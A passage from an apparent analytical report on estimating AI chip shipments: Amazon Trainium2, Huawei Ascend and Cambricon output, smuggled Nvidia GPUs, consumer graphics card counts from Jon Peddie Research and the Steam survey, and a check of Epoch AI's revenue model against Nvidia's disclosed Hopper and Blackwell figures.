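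The site count may also have been too high. In February Amazon (2026) described Project Rainier as having "500,000+ Trainium2 chips", and it often uses the name for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle had 500,000 chips rather than 714,000, the two sites had about 820,000, or 59% of Amazon's total, and the middle row's share would have been right. Amazon also aimed to provide Anthropic with a million chips by the end of 2025, according to Business Chief's *How is CEO Andy Jassy Leading Amazon’s AI Investments?*, but a goal doesn't show how many were installed.

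Rainier's share was hard to estimate because the chips elsewhere were hard to count. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. The available evidence pointed to a high share for Rainier. Amazon said that Trainium2 revenue had grown 150% in the third quarter of 2025, when Rainier was coming online. If all of that growth came from Rainier, it accounted for 60% of the quarter's Trainium2 revenue, plus any revenue it was already generating.

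A packaging forecast did better than the satellite images. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would package 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, almost the same as Epoch AI's revised estimate of 1.09 million deliveries. Adding the roughly 300,000 chips that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives about 1.4 million for the two years.

### What "landed" leaves open

Amazon didn't say whether its figure was for the end of December or for 5 February, the day of the announcement, or whether the chips had only been delivered or were already running. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also used the word "landed" on the earnings call, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* instead says "deployed", which implies without evidence that the chips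 were running. An analyst who relied on that article would not know that Amazon had left this open.

Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips could be higher or lower than its total at the end of 2025, depending on whether it counted delivered or running chips. If it counted deliveries up to 5 February, about 155,000 of the chips probably arrived after December, at Epoch AI's projected rate for early 2026. That leaves about 1.25 million at the end of 2025. If it counted running chips, and chips start running three months after delivery, those running on 5 February had arrived by early November. Another 200,000 would have arrived by the end of December, bringing the total to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's 10% margin of error covers most of this range, and Epoch AI doubts that Amazon would have said 1.4 million if it had 1.5 million.

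In a second announcement, in April, Amazon (2026) said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the past 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Trainium2 add up to about 1.27 million over the same period, or 60% of the total. If the original figure of 2.5 million had been right and deliveries had followed the same pattern, Amazon would have received almost 2.3 million Trainium2 chips in those months, more than the 2.1 million it reported for all AI chips. The April figure therefore supports the revision. Amazon also used "deployed" for Nvidia GPUs it had yet to install, which suggests that "landed" means delivered, though the wording of a press release may not be that precise.

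Judging by the April total, the revised estimate may also leave out some chips. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Amazon, which would be a little over 400,000 of the 4.5 million GPUs that Nvidia sold that year. Adding 1.27 million Trainium2 chips gives only about 1.7 million, roughly 400,000 short of the April total. The missing chips could be Trainium3, the next generation, which Epoch AI left out of its February model for lack of evidence. Amazon may also have bought more from Nvidia than Epoch AI thinks. That would fit better with "more than half", because Trainium's share would be about 80% if the missing chips were all Trainium3.

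The number of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, is even more uncertain. SemiAnalysis's production chart implies about 200,000 in 2024. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips that year, which leaves about a million older ones after subtracting Trainium2. But each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so even a million of them would provide less than a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon's own chips.

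### Huawei: 200,000 or 800,000

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the faster 910C. Epoch AI collected the estimates below, which include figures from Bernstein, an investment research firm, and 36Kr, a Chinese business news outlet.

| Source | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
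| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 36Kr | about 400,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Bloomberg | – | – | – | about 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | – | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's own figures | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis for 2025 because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed and the other estimates reached the public only through news reports. That is reasonable, but it makes the figure depend heavily on one firm. Bernstein counts only 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis, but they add up to about 390,000 H100e against 556,000, because fewer of them are 910Cs. Bernstein's figure is below Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, which is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e.

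The first possible explanation for the differences is that some sources count dies and others count packages. The 910C has two logic dies, and the 910B has one. If SemiAnalysis's 653,000 were dies, Huawei made about 327,000 910Cs, which is close to Bernstein's and Bloomberg's figures. Epoch AI reads the number as finished chips, and nothing in its account suggests that SemiAnalysis meant dies. The match is still worth checking, because if the figure did refer to dies, Huawei's estimated 2025 output would fall from about 530,000 H100e to about 300,000. Even then, the total would be about 479,000 packages, more than twice the Commerce Department's figure. The difference between dies and packages can't explain the Financial Times's low number for 2024 either, because the 910B has only one die.

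A gap between production and sales doesn't explain much of the difference between the estimates. For Huawei to have made 800,000 chips and sold 200,000, it would have had to hold back three-quarters of a year's output, just as the US ban on Nvidia's H20 was pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Timing could explain smaller differences. If chips reach buyers about two months after production, about a sixth of a year's steady output would be sold the following year. That would reduce SemiAnalysis's 653,000 to about 540,000, still well above Bloomberg's 300,000.

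The Commerce Department's figure most plausibly excludes chips with foreign parts. Huawei bought and stockpiled TSMC logic dies and foreign HBM until the US tightened its export controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean HBM in the 910C, and believes Huawei used up much of its stockpile in 2025. If about 600,000 of that year's chips used foreign dies, SemiAnalysis and the Commerce Department could both be roughly right.

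However, the department can't have meant only chips made entirely in China. According to Epoch AI, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, still produced too little HBM at the start of 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascends. The number of all-Chinese chips should therefore have been well below 200,000 in 2025. The department may have been counting chips with Chinese logic dies, whatever memory they used. This is a guess, because neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish the split between Chinese and foreign dies.

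Counting chips from data centres still leaves uncertainty, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows. It estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Epoch AI uses satellite images to judge whether each building is running. In March 2026, it counted a building with water vapour above its cooling towers but left out another that had no vapour and still had a crane over it. It added the second building two months later, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the whole area. With full racks, the estimate would be about 107,000 H100e.

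Even a perfect count of the chips at this campus would cover only about 11% of the 710,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025. Because Huawei also sells chips to other companies, many of its chips are in buildings that nobody has linked to it.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, almost twice as many as in 2025. It based the estimate on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) available for each chip, because HBM is the scarcest part.

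| Chip | Source of memory | Units, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of this total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a Huawei plan reported by Tom's Hardware, and the other 750,000 chips are Epoch AI's own estimate. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but both figures depend partly on what Huawei hoped to make, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

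Unit growth also exaggerates the growth in computing power. The new 950 chips are slower than the 910C and have two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C. The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e, roughly two-thirds more than in 2025. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so extending this growth to 2027 requires identifying where the memory will come from.

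### Cambricon's reported units

Cambricon's shipments are much easier to estimate because it reports its unit sales. But the 117,436 units it sold in 2025 include both its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, and small "edge" chips for other devices. Epoch AI separates them using the revenue of each business. For 2024, it treats the 25,042 units that Cambricon made as Siyuan 590s and the rest of the 38,943 units sold as edge chips.

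| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge chips sold, 2024 | 38,943 − 25,042 | 13,901 |
| Revenue per edge chip, 2024 | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,901 | about 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold, 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 471 | about 7,200 |
| Siyuan 590s sold, 2025 | 117,436 − 7,204 | 110,232 |
| Revenue per Siyuan 590, 2025 | 6.48 billion yuan ÷ 110,232 | about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) |

The weak step is the first, which uses Cambricon's 2024 production of all products, 25,042 units, as its Siyuan 590 sales. This assumes that Cambricon made no edge chips that year and sold every 590 it made. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024 support the figure. An error here would barely change the 2025 count, because edge chips are a small part of it. If edge chips sold for half as much in 2025 as in 2024, the 2025 count would be about 14,400 edge chips and 103,000 Siyuan 590s.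 Even with no edge chips, Cambricon can't have sold more than 117,436 Siyuan 590s in 2025.

The implied price of 58,800 yuan is just below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in September 2025, as you would expect if large customers got discounts. It is also 26% higher than the 46,560 yuan implied for 2024, but that increase depends on the estimate of 2024 sales. If Cambricon sold only 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, the implied 2024 price would be 58,500 yuan and the increase would almost disappear.

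Epoch AI suggests that Cambricon gave ByteDance, probably its largest customer, a steep discount in 2024. But the largest customer provided 79.1% of revenue, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the units. On those figures, ByteDance paid only about 5% less per chip than the other buyers, so a discount could explain the price rise only if nearly every customer got one.

Bloomberg reported a 2026 target of 500,000 units, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Epoch AI's summary table assigns all 500,000 to those two chips, which looks like a mistake. Targets are also poor evidence of sales. In late 2024 Intel forecast that it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 AI chips in 2025, but in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and it apparently stopped reporting the product's revenue.

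### Smuggled chips

Counts of Chinese chips also leave out Nvidia GPUs smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers had legally bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022. Huawei made about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, less than the 1.3 million H100e between the low and high smuggling estimates.

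Estimates of Nvidia's worldwide shipments already include smuggled GPUs, because Nvidia books the revenue when it sells them to the first buyer. Adding them to the world total would count them twice. Smuggling does distort breakdowns by country or owner, because the chips appear to belong to the server assembler or small Asian cloud company that resold them. Counts of data centres are unlikely to find these chips, because whoever runs them has good reason to hide the sites.

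Known smuggling cases give only a rough idea of the scale. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million, and possibly up to $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China. At about $40,000 per GPU, that is 12,500 to 62,500 GPUs. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Comparing orders with installed chips could reveal smuggling that sales figures miss, but it requires access to both the order records and the data centres.

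## Consumer graphics cards

A consumer graphics card is a circuit board that carries a GPU and its own memory and plugs into a desktop PC. Nvidia sells its consumer GPUs as GeForce, and AMD sells its as Radeon. Most people buy the cards for games, but the cards can also run AI models. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works on a GeForce card much as it does on an H100. Epoch AI leaves consumer cards out of its dataset, so anyone who wants to include them needs a separate estimate.

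Most of the methods for data-centre chips work badly for consumer graphics cards. Neither Nvidia nor AMD reports how many cards it sells. Estimates based on HBM and CoWoS supply don't help, because consumer cards use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging. There is also no useful average price. Nvidia's current cards had list prices from $249 for the RTX 5050 to $1,999 for the RTX 5090, and shops often charge a different price. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* put the RTX 5090 at over $4,000 in May 2026.

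Nvidia sells most of its consumer GPUs to board makers such as Asus and MSI, which build the cards and sell them to distributors, PC makers and shops. Each of these companies adds its own margin, so Nvidia receives less than the shop price, and it doesn't publish what it charges the board makers.

### Nvidia's revenue as an upper limit

Nvidia breaks down its revenue in two ways, and both combine consumer cards with other products. In the quarter to October 2026, Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion and the Graphics segment $9.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia defines Edge Computing as PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile base stations, robots and cars. Graphics cards presumably come under "PCs", according to PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming*. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists GeForce GPUs and workstation GPUs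 under Graphics. It puts cars in the other segment, Compute & Networking.

| | Edge Computing | Graphics segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, quarter to October 2026 | $8.2B | $9.8B |
| Growth over a year | 42% | 62% |
| GeForce GPUs | Included | Included |
| Workstation GPUs | Included | Included |
| Cars | Included | Excluded |
| Some data-centre sales | Excluded | Apparently included |

The last row is an inference. Both splits add up to the same company total, and the Graphics segment is $1.6 billion larger than Edge Computing even though it leaves out cars. It must therefore contain at least $1.6 billion that the other split assigns to Data Center. There is a similar gap in the accounts for the year to January 2026. The Graphics segment had revenue of $22.5 billion, but gaming, professional graphics and the small "OEM and other" line add up to $19.9 billion. Nvidia doesn't explain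 the difference. Edge Computing is therefore the better upper limit on GeForce revenue, since it should include all of that revenue and no data-centre revenue.

Until January 2026, Nvidia reported gaming revenue separately, which put a much tighter limit on graphics card sales. Gaming revenue was $16.0 billion for the year, or 72% of the revenue now reported as Edge Computing. That figure included more than graphics cards. According to TweakTown, it covered GeForce chips for desktops and laptops, the chip in Nintendo's Switch 2 console and the game-streaming service GeForce NOW.

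When Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in May 2026, Overclock3D suspected in *Nvidia no longer reports its “gaming” revenue separately in its financials* that this revenue was about to fall and that the new combined category would hide it. The new category could hide such a fall. In the last quarter with both sets of figures, gaming revenue fell 13% from the previous quarter, to $3.7 billion, which Nvidia attributed in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* to lower stocks in the sales channel after the holidays. Yet the combined category rose slightly, from $5.79 billion to $5.81 billion, because workstation sales grew.

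The same thing seems to have happened since. In the quarter to July 2026, Edge Computing revenue grew 13%. Nvidia attributed the growth to workstations and said consumer PC sales had slowed. If gaming revenue were still $3.7 billion in the October quarter, it would be 45% of Edge Computing revenue. At its January share of 64%, it would be $5.2 billion.

Edge Computing revenue only weakly limits the number of cards Nvidia could have sold, because an upper limit has to use the lowest plausible price. If Nvidia gets $100 for the GPU in its cheapest cards, the $8.2 billion would pay for 82 million of them in one quarter, about seven times as many graphics cards as the whole industry ships. The limit is more useful for an expensive model. If Nvidia gets at least $1,500 for each RTX 5090, it can't have sold more than about 5.5 million that quarter, though the true number is surely far lower.

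### Jon Peddie Research's shipment counts

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm in California, publishes the most widely quoted count of graphics cards. The count covers "add-in boards", the industry's name for cards that plug into a PC, whether a PC maker installs them or a customer buys them separately. It excludes laptop GPUs because they don't come on separate cards.

Worldwide shipments of graphics boards fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 9.9% from the previous quarter and 6.6% from a year earlier (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Shipments normally rise in the third quarter, by an average of 13.6% over the past ten years (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). An analyst who applied that average to the second quarter's 12.5 million boards would have predicted about 14.2 million,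 26% more than actually shipped.

The count measures boards that enter the sales channel, not cards that reach users. Peddie attributes the fall partly to PC makers, which rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter and then bought less. That would not affect a count of sales to users. He also thinks gamers bought early to avoid price rises. Both effects move shipments between quarters, so a four-quarter total is more reliable than the count for any single quarter.

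The table shows the recent counts and the number of desktop CPUs that the firm counted in the same quarter.

| Quarter | Boards | Desktop CPUs | Boards per 100 CPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6M | 21.7M | 53 |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0M | 19.2M | 63 |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5M | 21.0M | 55 |
| Q1 2026 | about 11.4M (from the growth rate) | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5M | 14.0M | 89 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2M | 17.4M | 64 |

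The ratio in the last column can exceed 100% because many boards go into PCs that people already own. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts that it will reach 130%. eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* wrongly describes it as the share of desktop PCs shipped with a separate graphics card. The ratio jumped to 89% in the second quarter of 2026 mostly because CPU shipments fell.

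Headlines can also mislead by dropping decimals. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives 11 million in the headline and 11.5 million in the text.

The firm also counts GPU chips. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that these shipments fell 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and ITHome's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026) gives the total as 72.8 million. Most of these are graphics circuits built into ordinary processors, so the total is a poor measure of graphics card shipments. Shipments of separate desktop GPUs, which are part of the total, fell 4%, while shipments of boards fell 9.9%. This may be because board makers received chips that they had not yet built into cards or shipped, or because the two counts have different errors.

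These counts are probably good enough to estimate the size of the market, but they are much less useful for individual models, because the public releases divide boards by GPU supplier, not by model. The full report costs $3,000. Nvidia's share was 90% in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, and fell 0.7 points in the third, which gives about 10 million Nvidia boards.

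Jon Peddie Research also estimates the installed base, the number of cards in use, but its forecasts have changed a lot. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast 119 million boards in use at the end of 2028. Nine months later, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) forecast 163 million for the same date, 37% more. An installed base changes slowly unless shipments change enormously, so the revision suggests that the firm's assumptions about future sales or how long people keep cards are unreliable.

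The releases also mention data-centre boards, but the figures may be a poor guide to AI chip shipments. Peddie (2025) reported that these boards were up "an average of 145.5%" in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose only 25% over roughly the same period. The firm may have averaged the growth rates of several suppliers, in which case a small supplier that tripled its sales could account for most of the increase.

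### What the Steam survey measures

The best public evidence for individual models comes from PCs already in use. Each month, Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, invites a sample of its users to let its software record their hardware. It publishes the percentage of surveyed machines that contain each GPU. The survey is free and lists most laptop GPUs separately from desktop cards of the same name.

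Valve publishes shares but not the number of machines behind them, so an analyst needs an outside figure to turn a share into a number of cards:

cards in use = share of surveyed machines × number of active machines

sales in a period ≈ cards in use at the end − cards in use at the start + cards retired

"Retired" covers cards that broke, were put away or moved to a PC without Steam. A card that one Steam user sells to another doesn't count as retired, because it is still in the survey's population.

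Valve reported 132 million monthly active Steam users for 2021. Steam's record for concurrent users has since risen from about 27 million to more than 40 million. If monthly users grew in proportion, there are now almost 200 million. If people instead leave Steam running for longer, there could still be close to 130 million. The number of PCs may differ from the number of users, since some people use two PCs and some PCs have several users.

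### Sales of the RTX 5070

The RTX 5070, a mid-priced Nvidia card released in March 2025, shows how much the result depends on these inputs. In this example, its share of Steam machines rises from 2% to 4% in a year. These are round numbers for illustration, and an analyst would use Valve's figures for the two months being compared.

| Step | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active Steam machines | 130M | 200M |
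| Cards in use at the start (2%) | 2.6M | 4.0M |
| Cards in use at the end (4%) | 5.2M | 8.0M |
| Change | 2.6M | 4.0M |
| Cards retired (2% or 5% of those in use at the start) | 0.05M | 0.2M |
| Sales to Steam users | 2.65M | 4.2M |
| Share of buyers who use Steam | 90% | 70% |
| Total sales | 2.9M | 6.0M |

The high estimate is about twice the low one, mostly because they use different numbers of active machines. The share of buyers who use Steam is a guess based on little evidence. Retired cards have little effect on the estimate for a model this new. The table also uses a constant number of machines for the whole year. If that number had grown from 190 million to 200 million, the high estimate would rise by about 0.3 million.

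For an older model, the sales estimate can depend heavily on how many cards owners are assumed to have retired. Suppose a card's share fell from 5% to 4.5% of 130 million machines, a drop of 650,000 cards. If owners retired a million, the estimate is 350,000 sales. If they retired only 500,000, it is minus 150,000, which is impossible. The method therefore suits cards in their first two years or so, when few owners have replaced them.

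### Bias, corrections and delay

Steam users are not a random sample of people who own graphics cards. The survey misses people who play only games sold elsewhere, such as Fortnite, and it misses most office workstations. It also misses many machines bought for AI, since the owner of a Linux server with four cards has little reason to install Steam on it. Buyers of expensive cards with a lot of memory are more likely to be missed for this reason than buyers of an RTX 5060, so the survey probably understates sales of the cards that matter most for AI.

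Internet cafés caused the largest known error in Valve's Steam Hardware Survey. In 2018 Valve announced that it had been overcounting customers of cafés in China and South Korea since about August 2017. Its software was meant to count each machine once a year, but many cafés managed their PCs in a way that prevented this. Several hardware shares moved sharply after Valve corrected the method.

A similar jump occurred in March 2023. The proportion of surveyed users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose to about half, and the RTX 3060's share rose from under 5% to more than 10%. Both fell back the next month. Across 130 million machines, a five-point rise represents 6.5 million cards, more than half of the boards that Jon Peddie Research counts in a recent quarter. An analyst who relied on these monthly changes would have inferred an impossible sales boom in March and an impossible wave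 of retirements in April.

Averaging three months at each end of the period removes some of this noise, and a sudden change in the language figures is a good reason to skip a month. Small changes are hard to interpret even in normal months. A change of 0.1 percentage points represents 130,000 to 200,000 machines but could easily be chance, and Valve doesn't publish the sample size needed to check.

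The survey also lags behind shipments. After shipping, a card may spend weeks with a distributor or in an unsold PC before anyone uses it, and Valve then has to sample that machine. New models take even longer to appear because the survey groups the rarest GPUs under "other". The smallest listed shares are usually around 0.15%, or 195,000 to 300,000 machines, so a card can sell more than 100,000 units and still not be listed.

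Benchmark databases have less of a delay. The programs PassMark and 3DMark test a PC's speed, and their makers collect the results that users submit. PassMark publishes the number of results for each GPU, which grows within days of a card's launch. But most people who run these tests are enthusiasts and reviewers, who buy expensive cards more often than others do, and one owner can submit many results. These counts can suggest which of two similar cards of the same age is selling better. They can't give total sales, because nobody knows what fraction of owners run the test, and it probably differs between a $300 card and a $2,000 one.

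### Shops and marketplaces

Some shops publish sales data. Mindfactory, a German online retailer, has shown on its product pages how many of each item it has sold, and enthusiasts total these numbers every week. Amazon ranks its best-selling cards. Both sources are current and reflect real purchases, so they are good evidence of what people who build their own PCs in one country are buying.

Retailers' best-seller lists are poor evidence of world sales. After Nvidia's results for the July 2026 quarter, PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* found AMD's RX 9070 XT and RX 9060 XT at the top of the lists at Amazon and Mindfactory, although AMD had at most about a tenth of the world's board shipments at that time. The lists leave out the large numbers of Nvidia cards that PC makers buy. AMD also sells few models, so its buyers are concentrated on a few product pages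 while Nvidia's are spread over many.

Scaling up from one shop would make this worse. If a shop sells 2,500 cards a week, or 32,500 a quarter, it accounts for 0.3% of the 11.2 million boards shipped worldwide, so scaling up would multiply every error in its product mix by about 345.

Marketplaces such as eBay mostly record resales, which don't add to shipments, and a listing may never lead to a sale. They are more useful for tracking prices and for hints about when cards are retired. A surge in used cards from one generation, as when cryptocurrency miners sold theirs in 2022, suggests that owners are upgrading.

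### Combining the sources

Jon Peddie Research's quarterly counts add up to about 46.6 million boards for the year to September 2026. At a 90% share, Nvidia shipped about 42 million of them, and the RTX 5070 estimate of 2.9 to 6.0 million would be 7% to 14% of Nvidia's total. This is plausible for a popular card, since Nvidia sells about a dozen models at once.

The same comparison raises doubts about the guess that 70% to 90% of buyers use Steam. If there are 130 to 200 million Steam machines and 60% are desktops with a graphics card (the rest being laptops and PCs with built-in graphics), Steam covers 78 to 120 million of these desktops. Sales of 46.6 million boards a year could replace all of their cards every 1.7 to 2.6 years, faster than most gamers upgrade. A large share of boards must therefore go to PCs that Steam doesn't cover, or Jon Peddie Research's count is too high. If only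 half of RTX 5070 buyers used Steam, the high estimate would rise to 8.4 million cards.

Revenue can be used to check the price. Nvidia's $16.0 billion of gaming revenue in the year to January 2026, divided by 90% of the 44.8 million boards that Peddie reports for 2025, is about $400 per board. That revenue also includes laptop GPUs, console chips and a streaming service, so Nvidia's average revenue per desktop card must have been lower. The average board was worth about $730 in the third quarter of 2025, when Peddie valued the whole market at $8.8 billion. An analyst who divided Nvidia's revenue by the value of a finished board would undercount the cards, getting a little over half as many as one who used $400.

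### How much AI computing power consumer cards could add

An RTX 5070 can perform about 247 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.12 of an H100. (Nvidia advertises 988 trillion "AI operations" by counting 4-bit operations and assuming the chip can skip many of the zeros.) The RTX 5090 reaches about 0.42 and the cheaper RTX 5060 about 0.08. If the average Nvidia card equals 0.1 of an H100, a rough guess, the 10 million boards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 add up to about a million H100e.

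That is surprisingly large for a business that brings in so little of Nvidia's revenue. The revenue method gave roughly 1.4 million Blackwell chips for the October quarter, or about 3.5 million H100e at 2.5 each, and Epoch AI's estimate for TPUs adds another 2 million. On paper, consumer cards are much cheaper for the same arithmetic performance. At its list price, an RTX 5090 costs less than $5,000 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 for a B300.

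In practice, little of this capacity is used for AI. Most cards are in gaming PCs that are switched off or rendering games. An RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory, against 288 in a B300, so it can't hold a large model, and the links between consumer cards are too slow to train one across thousands of cards. If 5% of the cards did AI work, they would add about 50,000 H100e a quarter, less than 1% of the 5.5 million from Blackwells and TPUs. The 5% is a guess, but even if 20% did, they would add less than 4%. It is therefore reasonable to leave consumer cards out of a world total if the total is meant to cover chips that people use for AI.

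Consumer cards could matter more in China, where export controls restrict the supply of data-centre chips. Workshops there have rebuilt RTX 4090s and 5090s as server cards, some with extra memory, although the United States restricts exports of both models to China. A million RTX 5090s a year would equal about 420,000 H100e, almost 80% of Epoch AI's estimate for everything Huawei made in 2025. Revenue figures can't rule out sales on that scale, because at $1,500 each Nvidia would earn $1.5 billion from them, less than a tenth of its last reported annual gaming revenue. The Steam survey can't rule them out either, because it wouldn't cover cards in servers. Nobody has published a reliable count. A million is probably too high, but even 100,000 would provide as much computing power as a large data centre.

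## How close the estimates have come to disclosed numbers

The best test of a revenue-based count is Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped four million Hoppers and three million Blackwell packages (six million dies) outside China. He gave these figures in his keynote on 28 October 2025 (*NVIDIA at GTC October*, 2025), two days after Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended, so they cover almost the same period as the revenue Epoch AI uses to count chips.

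| To October 2025, China excluded | Nvidia | Revenue model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper packages | 4.0M | 4.3M | +8% |
| Blackwell packages | 3.0M | 2.54M (1.6M B200, 0.94M B300) | −15% |
| All packages | 7.0M | 6.84M | −2% |
| Computing power, at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell | 11.5M H100e | 10.7M H100e | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the total chip count, but less well in computing power, because the model underestimates the number of faster chips.

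Huang's figures are also round. If he rounded them to the nearest million, the true total was between 6.25 and 7.75 million packages, so the model's estimate could be from 9% too high to 12% too low. Rounding can explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, since 2.54 million packages contain 5.08 million dies, which would round to five million, not six. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company would probably round down. In that case, the true Blackwell count would be between 3.0 and 3.5 million packages, and the model's estimate would be 15% to 27% too low.

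The comparison also assumes that Huang was counting the past four quarters, as in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (2025). If he meant only 2025, as CRN understood him, the model's comparable count would be about 300,000 lower and its shortfall about 25%. (CRN also printed the Hopper total as four billion, which would make a Hopper cost $25.)

### The missing Blackwells

Epoch AI says the Blackwell gap may exist because it assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, overestimated the share of the more expensive B300, or set its Blackwell prices too high.

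Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce both errors but would not fully correct the Blackwell count. Lowering the Hopper count to 4.0 million means moving about $9 billion, which adds 225,000 Blackwells at the model's average Blackwell price of roughly $39,000. The Blackwell count would still be 8% short. Closing the whole Blackwell gap would take $18 billion, but Hopper brought in only about $12 billion to $16 billion between February and October 2025. Nvidia itself put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter before that, which leaves little room to move more.

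The mix of B200s and B300s can't explain the gap either. The model's counts and prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, which would have bought only 2.7 million chips even if all of them had been B200s at $37,000 each.

The remaining possibility is that Epoch AI's price estimates are too high. Three million packages for $100 billion is about $33,000 each, the bottom of its range for the B200, although more than a third of the chips were B300s. Even the lowest price in the range for each chip gives 2.87 million packages, so lower prices alone can't explain Huang's figure unless they fall outside the ranges or he rounded up. Moving $9 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell and lowering Blackwell prices by 8% would match both of Huang's counts and keep prices within the ranges.

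The gap matters for the estimates of later quarters because they use the same prices. Cutting the Blackwell price by 8% would raise the central estimate for the quarter to October 2026 from 1.78 million packages to 1.90 million. Cutting it by 15%, the full size of the gap, would raise it to about 2.03 million. Both are below the high case of 2.22 million.

### The gap in Hopper revenue

Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue is about $26 billion higher than Huang's figure of $100 billion. The table shows how much of the difference each explanation could account for.

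| Explanation | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| More software and cloud revenue than assumed | $1.3B per extra percentage point |
| Sales of the L40, which the model counts as Hopper | $2–3B, from one forecast for 2023 |
| Server parts other than GPUs | $6–8B, if they were 5–6% of the revenue |
| Revenue that belongs to Blackwell | About $9B, if it also corrects the Hopper count |
| Rounding by Huang | Up to the whole gap |

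Rounding probably explains most of the gap between $126 billion and Huang's $100 billion, because $126 billion rounded to one significant figure is $100 billion. Server parts may not explain any of it, because Huang's figure probably includes them. Software is the weakest explanation, since it would have to make up a fifth of the revenue to fill the gap alone.

If rounding explains the discrepancy, Huang's implied price of $25,000 is too low. At that price, $126 billion would have bought five million Hoppers, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to four million.

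### The coding error

Epoch AI first published its sales database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That was more than two months after Huang's keynote, so the modellers already knew the figure he disclosed when they released their estimate.

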